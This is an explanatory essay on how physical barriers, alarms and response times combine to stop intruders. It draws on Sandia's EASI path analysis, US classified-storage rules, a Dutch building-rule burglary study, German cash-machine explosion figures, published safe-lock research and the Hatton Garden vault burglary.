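Sandia National Laboratories, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, developed this idea into a method for protecting nuclear sites. Rivera, Robinson and colleagues (2013), in *Development of a Statistically Based Access Delay Timeline Methodology*, describe security as a race in which the defenders must detect the attack, delay the attackers and respond before they finish. They count the time an attacker spends on a task as delay only after detection, because an attacker whom nobody has noticed can in theory take as long as he likes. The defenders win the race if

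delay remaining after detection > response time.

The response time starts at the first alarm, so it includes the time someone takes to decide whether the alarm is real. A guard who studies camera images for three minutes before sending anyone uses up three minutes of the barrier's resistance time.

### The critical detection point

*Physical Protection System Design* (Aragon, 2013) defines the critical detection point as the last place on an attacker's path where detection still leaves the response force enough time. Suppose guards need 9 minutes to arrive, and a thief needs 1 minute to cross a yard, 2 to force an outer door, 8 to cut through a vault wall, and 4 to collect the contents and leave.

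An alarm at the start of the attack on the outer door leaves the guards 14 minutes, and one at the start of the cutting leaves them 12, so they arrive in time in both cases. An alarm inside the vault leaves only 4 minutes, and the guards arrive 5 minutes after the thief has gone. The critical detection point is therefore the outside of the vault wall.

The type of sensor matters as well as its position. The U.S. Army Test and Evaluation Command's handbook describes contact switches, which signal when a door opens, and vibration detectors, which signal when someone attacks the surface they are mounted on. If a vault door has only a contact switch, a burglar can use up the door's entire rated time before the alarm sounds. A burglar who cuts a hole without opening the door may never trigger the switch.

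People can also detect intruders. The handbook gives the example of a fence whose guards see every part of it at least once in the time an intruder needs to get through. Such a fence is worth much more than the same fence without guards, because a patrol should catch the intruder while he is still getting through.

### The EASI calculation

Attack times and guard response times vary, so Sandia's method gives a probability that the guards will arrive in time. Bennett (1977) introduced the Estimate of Adversary Sequence Interruption in *EASI*, and an analyst could run it on a programmable pocket calculator. It later became part of the standard teaching, and Garcia's (2007) textbook, *Design and Evaluation of Physical Protection Systems*, has an appendix on it.

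For a single sensor, the probability of interruption is

*P*(I) = *P*(D) × *P*(C) × *P*(delay > response),

where *P*(D) is the probability that the sensor detects the attack and *P*(C) is the probability that the alarm reaches the response force. The last term is the probability that the remaining delay is longer than the response time.

EASI treats both times as normally distributed, so their difference is also normal. *Users Guide for EASI Graphics* (Sasser, 1978) shows how to find that difference by subtracting the means and adding the variances. Analysts usually set each standard deviation at 30% of the mean. The figures in Sandia National Laboratories' training exercise *Path Analysis* (2011) follow this pattern closely, though the exercise does not state it as a rule. Sasser's example used values between 4% and 25%, so 30% is a fairly cautious convention.

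In the vault example, the remaining delay averages 12 minutes with a standard deviation of 3.6 minutes, and the response time averages 9 minutes with a standard deviation of 2.7 minutes. The guards' margin therefore averages 3 minutes, with a standard deviation of √(3.6² + 2.7²) = 4.5 minutes. The margin is positive with probability Φ(3 / 4.5), or about 0.75, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

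If the sensor detects 90% of attacks, 95% of alarms get through, and guards who receive an alarm arrive in time 75% of the time, the probability of interruption is 0.9 × 0.95 × 0.75, or about 0.64. The thief succeeds in the other 36% of attacks. In about 14 or 15 of every 100 attacks, the guards never receive an alarm, and in about 21 they receive one but arrive too late.

For the guards to arrive in time reliably, the delay after detection must exceed their response time by a wide margin. *MIL-HDBK-1013/1A*, a US military design handbook, advises that the delay after the first detection should generally equal the response time. Under EASI's assumptions, equal averages give the guards only an even chance of arriving in time, and the probability of interruption in this example would be 0.43.

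### Moving the sensor inside

Suppose the owner now moves the sensor from the outside of the vault wall to the inside. The thief still needs 12 minutes from the start of cutting, but only 4 of them come after the alarm. The average margin becomes −5 minutes, with a standard deviation of about 3, so guards who hear the alarm arrive in time in about 5% of cases. The probability of interruption falls from 0.64 to 0.04.

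The table compares this with other changes the owner could make. A wall that is twice as strong takes 16 minutes to cut through.

| Arrangement | Delay after alarm (min) | Response (min) | Probability that delay exceeds response | Probability of interruption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor outside | 12 | 9 | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| Sensor inside | 4 | 9 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Sensor inside, wall twice as strong | 4 | 9 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
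| Sensor outside, wall twice as strong | 20 | 9 | 0.95 | 0.81 |
| Sensor outside, faster guards | 12 | 6 | 0.93 | 0.80 |

A stronger wall makes no difference to whether the guards catch the thief if the sensor is inside the vault. If the sensor is outside, doubling the wall's resistance helps about as much as getting the guards there three minutes sooner. No wall can raise the probability of catching the thief above 0.855, because in the remaining cases the guards never get an alarm. Adding a second sensor inside the vault would add less than one percentage point.

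Sasser's example shows the same effect at a hypothetical nuclear site. A saboteur needs 10.6 minutes from the fence to the target and the guards need 4 minutes to respond, yet the probability of interruption is only 0.35. A camera in the yard detects 30% of intruders while the guards still have time to stop them. The sensor on the building's outer door detects 97%, but by then the saboteur is 3.6 minutes from finishing, so the guards arrive too late.

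Any one of several changes would raise the probability. If the guards take 3 minutes instead of 4, it rises to about 0.88. A hallway barrier that adds one and a half to two minutes brings it close to 0.9, and a camera that detects 80% of intruders raises it to 0.75. The sensor on the inner door detects 97% of intruders but adds almost nothing, because the saboteur is by then six seconds from the target.

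*UFC 4-021-02NF* (2006), a US military design guide, gives an example for a more ordinary building, where an intruder needs 8 minutes 39 seconds to climb a fence, get through two doors and finish work in an inner room. If the motion detector in that room is the first sensor to detect him, he needs about 3 more minutes to finish.

The attacker's goal also affects whether guards can arrive in time. In Sandia's 2011 exercise, guards with a response time of 146 seconds have a 0.54 probability of interrupting saboteurs trying to blow up plutonium. On the most vulnerable path to a store of reactor fuel at the same site, they have a 0.99 probability of interrupting thieves. The thieves need 120 seconds to take the fuel rods and another 140 to leave, and both periods count as delay. Guards have much less of this extra time to stop someone who only has to photograph a document or send a copy out of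 the building.

### Response times in the rules for secrets

US rules for classified papers combine storage with detection. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Storage* section, 32 CFR 2001.43, as it stood in July 2026, an agency that keeps Top Secret papers in a GSA-approved container must add one of three safeguards:

- a cleared employee inspects the container every two hours
- an alarm brings people to it within 15 minutes
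- the surrounding area has "security-in-depth", meaning several layers of other controls, and the container has a lock that meets FF-L-2740

An alarm is required in open storage, where papers can lie outside a container. Responders must arrive within 15 minutes if the area has security-in-depth and within 5 if it does not. For Secret papers in open storage, an agency can instead choose between inspections every four hours and an alarm with a 30-minute response. Secret papers in a GSA-approved container need no extra safeguard.

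These rules broadly follow the principle, since they require a faster response where there is less to slow an intruder. But they set the response time without calculating how long the intruder needs. Someone who enters an open storage area and photographs a document in four minutes has finished before a five-minute response arrives. A 15-minute response is also longer than the 10 man-minutes for which a Class 5 container resists forced entry.

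The rules make more sense if their purpose includes discovering a theft soon after it happens. An alarm does that even when the guards arrive too late to catch anyone.

Inspections are a much weaker form of detection than alarms. If an attack takes 30 minutes and starts at a random moment, an inspection every two hours has a 25% chance of happening during it, and one every four hours has a 12.5% chance. A spy who knows the schedule can reduce both figures to zero. An inspector who arrives after the attack will notice a forced drawer but not a surreptitious entry. STIG Viewer's *Information Security (INFOSEC)* (2026), a copy of a US defence checklist, allows random checks every four hours if a risk assessment supports them, but warns that they do not provide the immediate detection and response of an alarm.

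Intelligence Community Directive 705 is a separate set of rules for the secure rooms where US agencies handle their most closely held intelligence. NAVFAC (2022), the US Navy's construction command, explains that closed storage requires staff to put documents and hard drives into GSA-approved containers when not using them, while open storage allows staff to leave them out. Response time is usually limited to 15 minutes for closed storage and 5 minutes for open storage.

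*ICS 705-1*, one of the standards that carry out the directive, lets officials accept both lighter construction and a slower response at a site in the United States that has security-in-depth. This is reasonable if the outer layers detect an intruder early, because responders are then alerted sooner. If those layers slow the intruder without raising an alarm, the owner has accepted less delay and a slower response without getting earlier detection in return.

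### How far to trust the delay figures

EASI's result can't be more accurate than the times entered into it, and most of those come from very few trials. Rivera and colleagues report that budgets often limit delay tests to six or fewer repetitions, and that many tests have only one, two or three. An attacker exactly as good as the testers has a one in four chance of beating the fastest of three trials, and a one in seven chance of beating the fastest of six.

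The trials can also be biased in either direction. Testers get faster as they repeat a task, while a real attacker normally has one attempt, although he may rehearse on a mock-up. But a test that uses the wrong method can badly overstate the delay. *Selection Optimization of Testing Analysis* (Shull, 2021) describes a case in which analysts had assumed that one step would take 180 seconds, but a test showed that it took 35, which made the attack shorter than the response.

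The 30% convention does not allow for surprises of that size. With a mean of 180 seconds and a standard deviation of 54, EASI would put the probability of a time of 35 seconds or less at about 1 in 280. The convention describes how much a known attack varies from one attempt to the next, but largely leaves out the chance that somebody finds a much better attack. For a certified safe, that chance may well be the larger source of uncertainty, since testers try only a few attacks.

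Because they lack data, many analysts use the fastest time they have for every step. Rivera and colleagues object that this makes attacks look unrealistically quick, because nobody has perfect luck at every step, and that it distorts long attacks most. The result also depends on how finely the analyst divides the work. If blowing a hole in a wall is split into six steps, the six minimum times may add up to much less than the minimum time for the whole job.

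EASI has the opposite quirk. If an analyst enters the 12 minutes in the vault example as two separate tasks of 8 and 4 minutes, each with a 30% standard deviation, the probability of interruption rises from 0.64 to 0.67, even though the vault has not changed. EASI assumes that the two times vary independently, so a slow first task can offset a fast second one, but a skilled burglar is likely to be fast at both.

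Modelers have mainly responded by using Bayesian statistics, which start from experts' estimates and adjust them as test results come in. Rivera and colleagues argue that this makes better use of a few trials and shows how uncertain the total delay is. The Japan Atomic Energy Agency (JAEA, 2014) also extended the EASI calculation to express uncertainty and variability.

Sandia National Laboratories' *Risk Informed Timeline Development* (2022) shows the limits of applying this idea. Two individual experts and one group estimated the time and chance of success for each step of an attack. Their answers differed so much that the analysts had low confidence in the numerical results and suggested bringing the experts together to discuss their reasons and running more tests. Reporting this uncertainty is more useful than giving a single number, but no statistical method can supply an attack that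 neither the experts nor the testers thought of.

### Attackers who choose their path

EASI analyses one path at a time, and Sasser acknowledges that it does not identify which path to examine. An attacker will look for the easiest path. A vault with a 12-minute wall may have a 3-minute ceiling, or a door that opens with a stolen card.

A site is only as well protected as its worst path, so Sandia National Laboratories searches all the paths the analyst can list. Its training course *Evaluation of Physical Protection Systems* (2007) says that a typical facility has hundreds. The analyst draws the site as a series of areas separated by layers, each made up of elements such as doors, walls and fences. Software combines these elements into paths, calculates the probability of interruption for each path, and ranks the paths from worst to best.

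The theory also allows for attackers who change their behaviour. Rivera and colleagues expect a sensible attacker to move quietly until the critical detection point and then as fast as possible, since an alarm after that point comes too late to stop him. A burglar might spend an hour silently picking the outer door, then attack the vault with the fastest tool available, however loud.

This is a good answer to the objection that attackers adapt, but it covers only the elements and methods in the analyst's database. Employees are a particular problem because they may know how to bypass several layers at once. Sandia's course uses separate worksheets, outside the software, to analyze employees who act alone.

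### The attacker nobody notices

The modelers' formula already accounts for attackers who have unlimited time because they avoid detection. An undetected attack adds nothing to the probability of interruption, however strong the barrier is. Thieves who work in a vault over an unguarded weekend are in this position.

The detection probabilities are estimates too, and an intelligent attacker can change them. The Army handbook explains how someone with access to a building during working hours can attach a wire that bypasses a door switch and come back at night. It describes the line that carries the signal to the guards as the easiest part of an alarm system to defeat. A sensor that detected 90% of testers may therefore detect none of the burglars who have prepared this way.

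Adding sensors helps only if they fail for different reasons. Two sensors that each detect 90% of attacks together miss only 1% if their failures are independent. If both use the same cable and the burglar cuts it, they miss everything. Analysts usually assume independence unless they know of a shared weakness, so they overestimate the chance of detection when they overlook one.

### From buildings to networks

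Winn Schwartau, an American security writer, applied the same inequality to computer networks in his book *Time Based Security* (1999). Protection time must exceed detection time plus reaction time, or *P* > *D* + *R*. If an administrator needs 10 minutes to notice an intruder and 20 to shut him out, the protection has to last more than 30 minutes. If it fails at once, the intruder has 30 minutes of access and can copy 18 gigabytes at 10 megabytes per second.

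Computers now run many alarms and locks, so physical and network security increasingly have to be assessed together. Gordon and Wyss (2005), also at Sandia, examined two methods for doing this, using the same probabilities of detection, interruption and neutralization (the chance that the response force defeats the attackers once it arrives). An intruder who controls the alarm computer could lower the probabilities of detection and interruption without touching a barrier.

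Software can respond faster than any guard, because it can cut a connection within seconds of an alarm. *D* and *P* are harder to establish, because network intruders can go unnoticed for weeks and firewalls have no time rating. Without a measured *P*, an administrator can still use the inequality to see that faster detection helps, but not to check whether the defence is sufficient.

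## Burglary statistics and building rules

A laboratory test can show that a door resists trained testers for three minutes, but not how many burglaries the door prevents, which depends on who tries it, how long they stay and what else they could steal. Comparing homes with and without strong doors doesn't help much, because people who expect burglars are more likely to buy strong doors. The best evidence comes from a building rule that required such doors in the homes of people who had not chosen them.

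### The Dutch building rule

Since 1 January 1999, builders in the Netherlands have had to fit certified burglar-resistant locks, windows and doors wherever burglars can easily reach an opening to get a permit for a new home. Vollaard and van Ours (2011), in *Does Regulation of Built-in Security Reduce Crime?*, treated the rule as a natural experiment, an outside change that divides similar people into two groups much as a lottery would. They compared burglary in homes built before and after the rule took effect.

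Dutch homes take about two years to finish after the permit, so the researchers counted homes completed from 2001 onwards as covered by the rule. Their burglary figures come from an annual national telephone survey from 2005 to 2008, which includes crimes that victims never reported to the police. They matched the answers to a national register of buildings and identified 9,784 people in homes completed since 1993. They counted burglaries from the past 24 months in which the thief had taken something.

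Burglars had stolen from 2.15% of the households in the older homes and 1.61% of those in the newer ones. After adjusting for differences in households, homes, neighbourhoods, provinces and survey years, Vollaard and van Ours estimated a fall of 0.56 percentage points, or 26%. In annual terms, the rate fell from about 1.1% to 0.8%.

There are good reasons to think the rule caused the fall in burglary. The adjustments hardly changed the result, so the two groups were probably already much alike. Few buyers knew about the rule, and housing was so scarce that they could not choose a home for its locks. Vandalism, which better doors should not affect, shows no similar drop.

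But the size of the fall is uncertain. The range within two standard errors of the estimate is about 7% to 45%. The table shows the results of other comparisons.

| Comparison | Change (percentage points) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Homes built 1993–2005 | −0.56 | 0.20 |
| Homes built 1997–2004 | −0.62 | 0.36 |
| Homes built 1998–2003 | −0.47 | 0.52 |
| Homes built 1999–2002 | −0.85 | 0.50 |
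| Homes built 1993–2005, adjusted for age of home | −0.70 | 0.60 |
| Homes built 1993–2005, counting attempts as well | −0.29 | 0.40 |

The fairest comparison is between homes built just before and just after the change, because they differ least in other ways. The estimates from that comparison are about as large as the main one, but they rest on so few burglaries that chance could explain them. The standard errors may also be somewhat too small, because the method treats provinces as the independent units and the country has only 12. The rule probably reduced burglary, but the 26% figure is rough.

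### Stopped at the door

The figures on attempts suggest that the new doors and windows worked mainly by making break-ins fail, although VoxEU's *Reducing invitation crime*, a summary of the study for a general audience, calls them an effective deterrent. The share of households with either a burglary or an attempt fell only from 4.32% to 4.12%. Subtracting the completed burglaries shows that the share with only attempts rose from 2.17% to 2.51%. Among targeted households, the share that had only attempts therefore rose from 50% to 61%.

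Burglars seem to have tried the new homes about as often as the old ones but failed more often. A few minutes of extra delay would have this effect, so the result supports the idea that resistance measured in a laboratory also matters at a real door. In the suburbs, the combined rate of burglaries and attempts was a percentage point higher for the newer homes, but the rate of completed burglaries stayed at about 2%. Vollaard and van Ours think that new suburban homes attracted more burglars and the doors kept the extra ones out. If so, the 26% understates the doors' effect.

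The study compares one level of protection with what builders used before. It can't show whether an RC3 door prevents more burglaries than an RC2 door, or how many burglaries each extra minute of resistance prevents. Locks, frames and windows also changed together, so the study can't show which mattered most.

### Where the burglars went

A burglar who fails to break into a new home may break into an older one instead. If this happened with every prevented burglary, the rule would have protected some households at the expense of others without reducing the total number of burglaries.

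To test for this displacement, Vollaard and van Ours used the answers of 57,422 people living in homes built before 2001. If burglary had been displaced, older homes would have suffered more of it where there were many new homes nearby. They found no significant increase, either within neighbourhoods of about 3,000 households or within municipalities of about 16,000. In neighbourhoods outside city limits, older homes were safer near new ones, perhaps because burglars could not tell which homes had the better doors. Bicycle theft and theft from cars were slightly more common around the new homes, but chance could explain both differences.

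This test was too weak to show whether burglaries moved to older homes. Suppose new homes make up 10% of a municipality, and all the burglaries prevented there move to the other 90%. The burglary rate in the older homes would then rise by 0.56 × 0.1 / 0.9, or about 0.06 percentage points. The study's estimate for such a municipality is a rise of 0.085 points with a standard error of 0.162, which is consistent with both complete displacement and none. The neighbourhood figures are some evidence against displacement within the same few streets, but burglars can easily travel further.

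The published version of *Does Regulation of Built-in Security Reduce Crime?* concludes that there is no clear evidence of harm to older homes. The abstract of the 2010 working paper with the same title calls this evidence "ambiguous", which is a better description.

### A margin of thirty euros

The doors, windows and locks added about €430 to the cost of a home, less than 0.2% of the average price. Vollaard and van Ours valued each prevented burglary at €4,700, a figure that includes police and court costs and is adapted from British research. At that value, the rule saved about €14 per home in the first year. Over 75 years, discounted at 2.5% a year, the savings come to €460 per home.

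The rule's benefits exceed its costs by €30 per home, a narrow margin given such uncertain inputs. At a discount rate of 3%, the benefit would be about €405 and the rule would lose money. The statistical range for the fall in burglary, 7% to 45%, gives benefits of roughly €130 to €790. The calculation also assumes that no burglaries moved elsewhere and that locks from 2001 will still keep out the same share of burglars in the 2070s, which is doubtful because power tools are getting cheaper and stronger.

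However, the rule requires the same doors in every new home, though the average Dutch home was burgled only once every 66 years. An owner who faces a much higher risk, such as a jeweller, could gain far more from the same €430.

### Households that choose their own locks

Surveys of victims in Britain show much larger effects. *Research reveals best burglary deterrents, and identifies those most at risk* (Breese, 2019) reports on work led by the criminologist Andromachi Tseloni at Nottingham Trent University. The best combination, which made homes 49 times more protected than homes with no security, was window locks, indoor lights on a timer, double locks or deadlocks on the doors, and outside lights on a timer or sensor. By the same calculation, the Dutch rule made new homes only about 1.35 times more protected.

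Different baselines explain part of this difference. Tseloni's team compared well-equipped homes with homes that had no security devices. In the Dutch sample, about 91% of homes already had outside lights and extra locks before the rule, so certified doors could add less protection.

Self-selection probably explains another part. British households chose their own devices, and those with four may also live in safer streets, be at home more often or remember to lock up. Such comparisons can be misleading. According to Breese, for example, homes with only an alarm had a slightly higher risk of burglary than homes with no security. People may well buy an alarm because they live in a risky area or have already had a break-in, and the alarm itself is unlikely to attract burglars.

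A similar puzzle appears in the Dutch data, where homes with a voluntary security label had a burglary rate 0.37 percentage points higher than otherwise comparable homes. The label required more than the 1999 rule, including burglar-resistant garage doors. Chance could explain the difference, or towns may have pressed for the label where burglary was worst.

Even without self-selection, the British surveys would be weak evidence about time ratings. Two of the four devices are lights, which add no delay, and a householder who reports having a deadlock usually doesn't know what test it passed. The surveys are more useful as a reminder that burglars also respond to signs that somebody is at home or watching.

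### Explosives and cash machines

Another common measure is the share of burglaries that are attempted but not completed, which was half in the older Dutch homes. A higher share may mean better barriers, but it may also mean clumsier burglars or victims who have become more willing to report a scratched door frame. The figures also exclude burglars who see a strong door and leave without trying it.

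German police figures on cash machines show how much this share can change with the attackers' choice of method. Gangs blow the machines open at night, mostly between two and five. The table combines the federal police report for 2023, *Angriffe auf Geldautomaten* (Bundeskriminalamt), with a government answer to parliament, *Sprengung von Geldautomaten in den Jahren von 2005 bis 2025* (Bundesregierung, 2026).

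| Year | Attacks with explosives | Attackers got cash | Stayed attempts | Used solid explosives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 349 | 142 | 59% | 5% |
| 2020 | 414 | 158 | 62% | 27% |
| 2021 | 392 | 189 | 52% | 64% |
| 2022 | 496 | 298 | 40% | 80% |
| 2023 | 461 | 276 | 40% | 87% |
| 2024 | 269 | 144 | 46% | – |

In 2019 most gangs pumped gas into the machine and ignited it, and more than a third of attacks caused no explosion. In 2023 nearly all gangs used solid explosives, and only 16% of attacks caused no explosion. The share of attacks that got no further than an attempt fell by a third between 2020 and 2022 because the gangs had found a more reliable method. There is no sign that the machines had become weaker.

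Better protection against gas may have pushed gangs towards solid explosives. The European gas test for cash-machine safes dates from 2012 and does not cover solid explosives. R+V Versicherung, which insures about a quarter of Germany's cash machines, says in its press release *Zahl der gesprengten Geldautomaten sinkt deutlich* that criminals have repeatedly changed their methods. But neither R+V nor the Bundeskriminalamt attributes the switch to gas-resistant machines, and gas attacks failed so often that gangs had reason enough to look for another method.

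The new method was also more dangerous. Solid explosives threw pieces of wall across bank branches and damaged the flats above them. German insurers put the total damage for 2022 at about €110 million, while the gangs took about €30 million in cash. A stronger barrier can lead attackers to use more force near bystanders, and a time rating does not measure this side effect.

The evidence for displacement is stronger here than for Dutch homes. The Bundeskriminalamt thinks that pressure from Dutch police, and above all better prevention by Dutch banks, drove gangs into Germany. It gives no counts of Dutch explosions to support this, but 160 of the 201 suspects identified in 2023 lived in the Netherlands. It also links the same network to explosive burglaries at jewellers' shops in the Netherlands, Belgium and Germany.

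### Why the explosions fell

Since 2023 the number of explosions in Germany has dropped sharply. The government had no final national figure for 2025 when it answered parliament in May 2026, but several states have published their own:

- Hesse went from 61 explosions in 2023 to 24 in 2024 and 6 in 2025, the last figure coming from Polizei Hessen's *Polizeiliche Kriminalstatistik 2025 für Hessen* (2026). By 18 October 2026 attackers there had taken no cash all year, according to n-tv's *Geldautomatensprenger gehen 2026 in Hessen bislang leer aus* (2026).
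- Baden-Württemberg had 42, 43 and 15 in the same three years and none in the first half of 2026, according to a document from its parliament, the Landtag von Baden-Württemberg.
- Berlin had 24 in 2023, a record 44 in 2024 and 6 in 2025, according to the city government's answer to its parliament, the Abgeordnetenhaus von Berlin.

R+V credits banknote-staining systems, fog machines and reinforced concrete pavilions. It advises banks on such measures, so it has an interest in their success. Berlin's government instead credits convictions. That is plausible because a few people can carry out many of the attacks. Prosecutors charged 16 people over a single series of 51 explosions between November 2021 and January 2023. Banks and police stepped up their efforts at about the same time, so the two effects cannot be distinguished in the national totals.

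If the bank measures did help, most of them did so without making the safe harder to open. Staining stolen notes and keeping less cash in the machine both make a successful theft worth less. Locking the lobby from 11 p.m. to 6 a.m., which the banks also agreed to encourage, adds a barrier in front of the machine. None of these measures would change a certificate for the safe.

Cash-machine attacks fell in Germany, but few seem to have moved to Austria, an obvious alternative. Austria had 13 explosions in 2023, 13 in 2024 and 14 by September 2025, according to Vienna.at (2025), while Germany's total fell by 192 between 2023 and 2024 alone. Some gang members may have turned to other crimes, which would not appear in counts of cash-machine attacks.

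### An attacker with one target

Most of these burglars had many possible targets. A Dutch burglar who gave up at a new door could try another street, and a gang could drive to a branch with an older machine. A barrier protects its owner from such people if it makes the target a little harder than the alternatives. Someone who wants a particular company's model weights has no such alternatives, so a little extra difficulty may not deter him.

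Repeated attempts could remove most of the benefit of newer doors. In the Dutch figures, about half of targeted households in older homes lost something, compared with 39% in newer ones. If each attempt succeeds at those rates, the newer doors cut a burglar's chance of success by more than a fifth when he tries once. If he makes five attempts, his chance of succeeding at least once is 97% at the older home (1 − 0.5⁵) and 92% at the newer one (1 − 0.61⁵).

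This calculation assumes that the attempts are independent. A burglar who learns from each failure would have a better chance of getting in, while one whose tools can't defeat the door would fail all five times. The cash-machine gangs learned and changed their explosives. An attacker set on one target has at least as much reason to look for a method the test didn't cover.

Owners of such targets can't use statistics like these to check their barriers. Vollaard and van Ours needed nearly 10,000 households to detect a fall in burglary, and their estimate still had a wide range. A single vault may face one serious attempt in its lifetime, or none, so years without a theft don't show whether the vault is strong or nobody has tried it.

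## Certified barriers that were defeated

The remaining evidence comes from individual cases in which somebody opened a certified lock or broke into a vault. A case report can't show how often barriers fail, but it can show what failed. There are four main possibilities:

- The attackers used a method that the test excluded.
- They went through a part of the enclosure that nobody had rated.
- Somebody missed or ignored an alarm.
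- The barrier held for its rated time and gave way afterwards.

### Locks that researchers opened

Blaze's 2004 paper covers the mechanical combination locks on most commercial safes. Two later studies cover electronic locks. *No Mas* (Davis, 2019) describes a flaw in locks that protect cash machines, pharmacies and government secrets. *Cash, Drugs, and Guns* (Omo and Rowley, 2025) examines locks by SecuRam, a Chinese company that supplies Liberty Safe and other safe brands.

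| Research | Certificate | Resistance claimed | Result | Maker's reply | Change by the certifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blaze | UL Group 2 | "Moderate", against non-experts only | Usually 30 to 60 minutes | None known | None known |
| Davis | Probably FF-L-2740 on containers for classified papers | 20 man-hours without a trace | No time reported; equipment worth about $5,000 | Hired outside auditors, otherwise said little | None known |
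| Omo and Rowley | UL high-security electronic lock | No minutes in the class name | Seconds | Pressure from lawyers; apparently no update planned | Undecided when reported |

Blaze found that a practised person can usually work out the combination of a Group 2 lock in 30 to 60 minutes, without damaging it. On a three-number lock with 66 distinct positions per number, this takes at most 203 tries, although the lock has 287,496 combinations. Group 2 certifies resistance only to non-experts, so the result doesn't contradict the certificate.

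But Blaze considers the skill easier to learn than many other ways of opening a lock without a trace. A novice needs about as long as an expert, though novices fail more often on well-made locks. "Non-expert" therefore means little more than someone who hasn't practised, and an owner can't know whether a thief has. Some Group 2 locks are so precise that the method doesn't work on them, so 30 to 60 minutes is typical only of those it can open.

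Buyers could have chosen the more resistant Group 1 locks, which weren't much more expensive. Blaze thinks people avoided them because they usually need an extra step to open and are less forgiving of dialling errors. If so, many owners of strong safes accepted a weak lock for convenience.

The safe trade reacted angrily to Blaze's paper. Schneier (2005), in *Safecracking*, thought secrecy could be reasonably debated but that many of the locksmiths' comments were just mean. UL had added the stricter Group 2M shortly before the paper appeared. American Security's list of acceptable locks for TL safes omits plain Group 2, but nothing shows that Blaze's findings influenced this.

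### Electronic locks

Blaze left electronic locks out of the study and doubted that anyone knew how to measure their security. Later findings support that doubt. In *Side-channel Attacks on High-security Electronic Safe Locks*, a 2016 talk at the hacking conference DEF CON, the speaker reported recovering the owners' codes from two models of UL-listed Type 1 locks. According to the abstract, this worked from outside the locked safes without damaging the locks or the safes.

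Davis, a researcher at the security firm IOActive, attacked locks made by the Swiss company Dormakaba, which are used on cash machines, on Air Force One and to protect classified material on military bases, according to Boing Boing's *Security researcher cracks high-security lock used for ATMs, Air Force One* (2019). The method worked best on older models, according to Slashdot's *High-Security Locks For Government and Banks Hacked By Researcher*, which reproduces part of a Reuters report. These accounts give the price of Davis's equipment but no opening time, so they show that the attack was affordable but not whether the locks fell short of 20 man-hours.

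This case doesn't fit neatly into any of the four kinds of failure. The emanations requirement in the 2011 text of FF-L-2740 covers this broad kind of attack. If GSA's testers examined the same models under that rule, they were allowed to use the method. They may have missed it, or needed more than 20 man-hours to make it work. An older lock may also have passed an easier test.

Davis told Dormakaba and government officials about the flaw roughly a year before the talk. Boing Boing reports that the company hired outside auditors but mostly stonewalled. Davis calls the flaw an "unpatchable design pattern". If that is right, owners can only get rid of it by replacing their locks. Under GSA's rules, any technique that defeats a lock should end its approval, but neither account mentions a withdrawal. Dormakaba's *Safe Locks UL Certifications* lists dozens of the company's models as UL Type I,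 but Davis's abstract names no models to check against that list.

Omo and Rowley's result is the most extreme of the three. They report opening UL-certified high-security locks in seconds with a Raspberry Pi, a small hobbyist computer. A burglar using this method would not need to cut the steel, even on a TL-30 safe.

Those seconds don't include the research. Omo and Rowley began with one lock from Liberty Safe, after learning that the company had given a safe's unlock code to the authorities, then studied several families of SecuRam locks. A thief who had to repeat that work would need far longer than a few seconds, but one who obtained a finished tool could skip it and open one safe after another. For an attack like this, a useful work factor needs separate figures for developing the method and reusing it.

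The lock maker's lawyers tried to intimidate the researchers, according to the page for Embedded.fm's podcast interview with them, *519*. Low Ready Magazine's *Major security vulnerability discovered at SECURAM* reports that the company apparently planned no update for the affected locks, and leaves open whether certifiers will withdraw their approval.

### Codes the owner doesn't control

In a letter to the National Counterintelligence and Security Center, Senator Wyden (2024) warned that many electronic safe locks accept a reset code that only the manufacturer knows. The US government had already barred such codes from its own containers. Sargent and Greenleaf, SecuRam's main American competitor, confirmed that many of its products have them. According to the company's written policy, the codes help owners and their families when someone loses the normal code. The company's locks for government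 secrets don't have reset codes.

In answers attached to the letter, the Defense Department said that FF-L-2740 prohibits reset codes and accessible ports. The specification bans the ports explicitly, but it bans reset codes only by implication, through its requirements for surreptitious and covert entry. The department explained that naming the codes would mean identifying a whole series of other ways in. Wyden takes the harsher view that the government protected its own agencies without informing the public. Both can be true, since a list of forbidden weaknesses would help thieves as well as buyers.

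SecuRam's locks weren't approved for government use. The department didn't know whether the company had ever submitted any for testing, so the lack of approval doesn't show that they failed the government's test.

If a lock has a reset code, a thief can try to get the code by bribing an employee or hacking the manufacturer, without having to defeat the lock, and a government can demand it by law. A timed attack on the lock doesn't measure these risks. Davis's work shows that a lock can meet the stricter government standard and still be unsound, but the standard at least rules out reset codes, which a commercial buyer may never hear about.

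### Hatton Garden

Thieves broke into an underground vault of safe-deposit boxes in Hatton Garden, London's jewellery district, over the Easter weekend of 2015. An alarm went off, and the monitoring company phoned the Metropolitan Police at 12.21 a.m. on Good Friday, but the police graded the call as needing no response (Allen, 2015, *MPS admits it did not respond to Hatton Garden intruder alarm*). Staff called officers to the building on Tuesday morning.

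A police commander, Peter Spindler, later blamed a failure of "systems and processes". *‘Systems failure’ in Hatton Garden raid* (Allen, 2015) reports that the police hadn't followed their own procedures for alarm companies and probably should have gone to the building. The keyholders for the businesses there also learned of the alarm, so more than one group had a chance to discover the burglary.

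The thieves had more than 96 hours between the alarm and the discovery, though they may not have worked the whole time. Vault doors in UL's highest class must resist attack for two hours. Even if pauses doubled or tripled that time, the wall of such a vault would have failed long before anyone came, so no grade of barrier would have made up for the missing response.

The thieves bypassed the vault door by using a heavy-duty drill to make a hole in the wall 50 cm deep, 25 cm high and 45 cm wide, according to Hoscik (2015), in *Met releases Hatton Garden vault raid photos*. Dearden (2015), in *Hatton Garden jewellery heist*, describes the wall as two feet of concrete and lists an angle grinder, concrete drills and crowbars among the tools left behind. Neither article gives a rating for the wall or the door.

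The hole's area was at most 174 square inches, well above the 96 that count as entry in an American vault test. But the European strongroom test requires a hole that a block 35 cm across can pass through. A hole only 25 cm high would be too low for that block, so laboratory testers might have had to keep drilling after making a hole large enough for the thieves.

Reports differ slightly on how many boxes the thieves opened. The Independent's *Hatton Garden jewellery burglary* gives 72, including five that were vacant and 11 that the company had been about to drill open itself over unpaid fees. The Conversation's *The garden of British crime* gives 73, puts the loss at about £14 million, and reports that seven men were found guilty in January 2016. It also mentions that the plan involved getting copies of the vault keys. A stronger door might therefore have made little difference, even if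 the thieves had chosen to enter through it.

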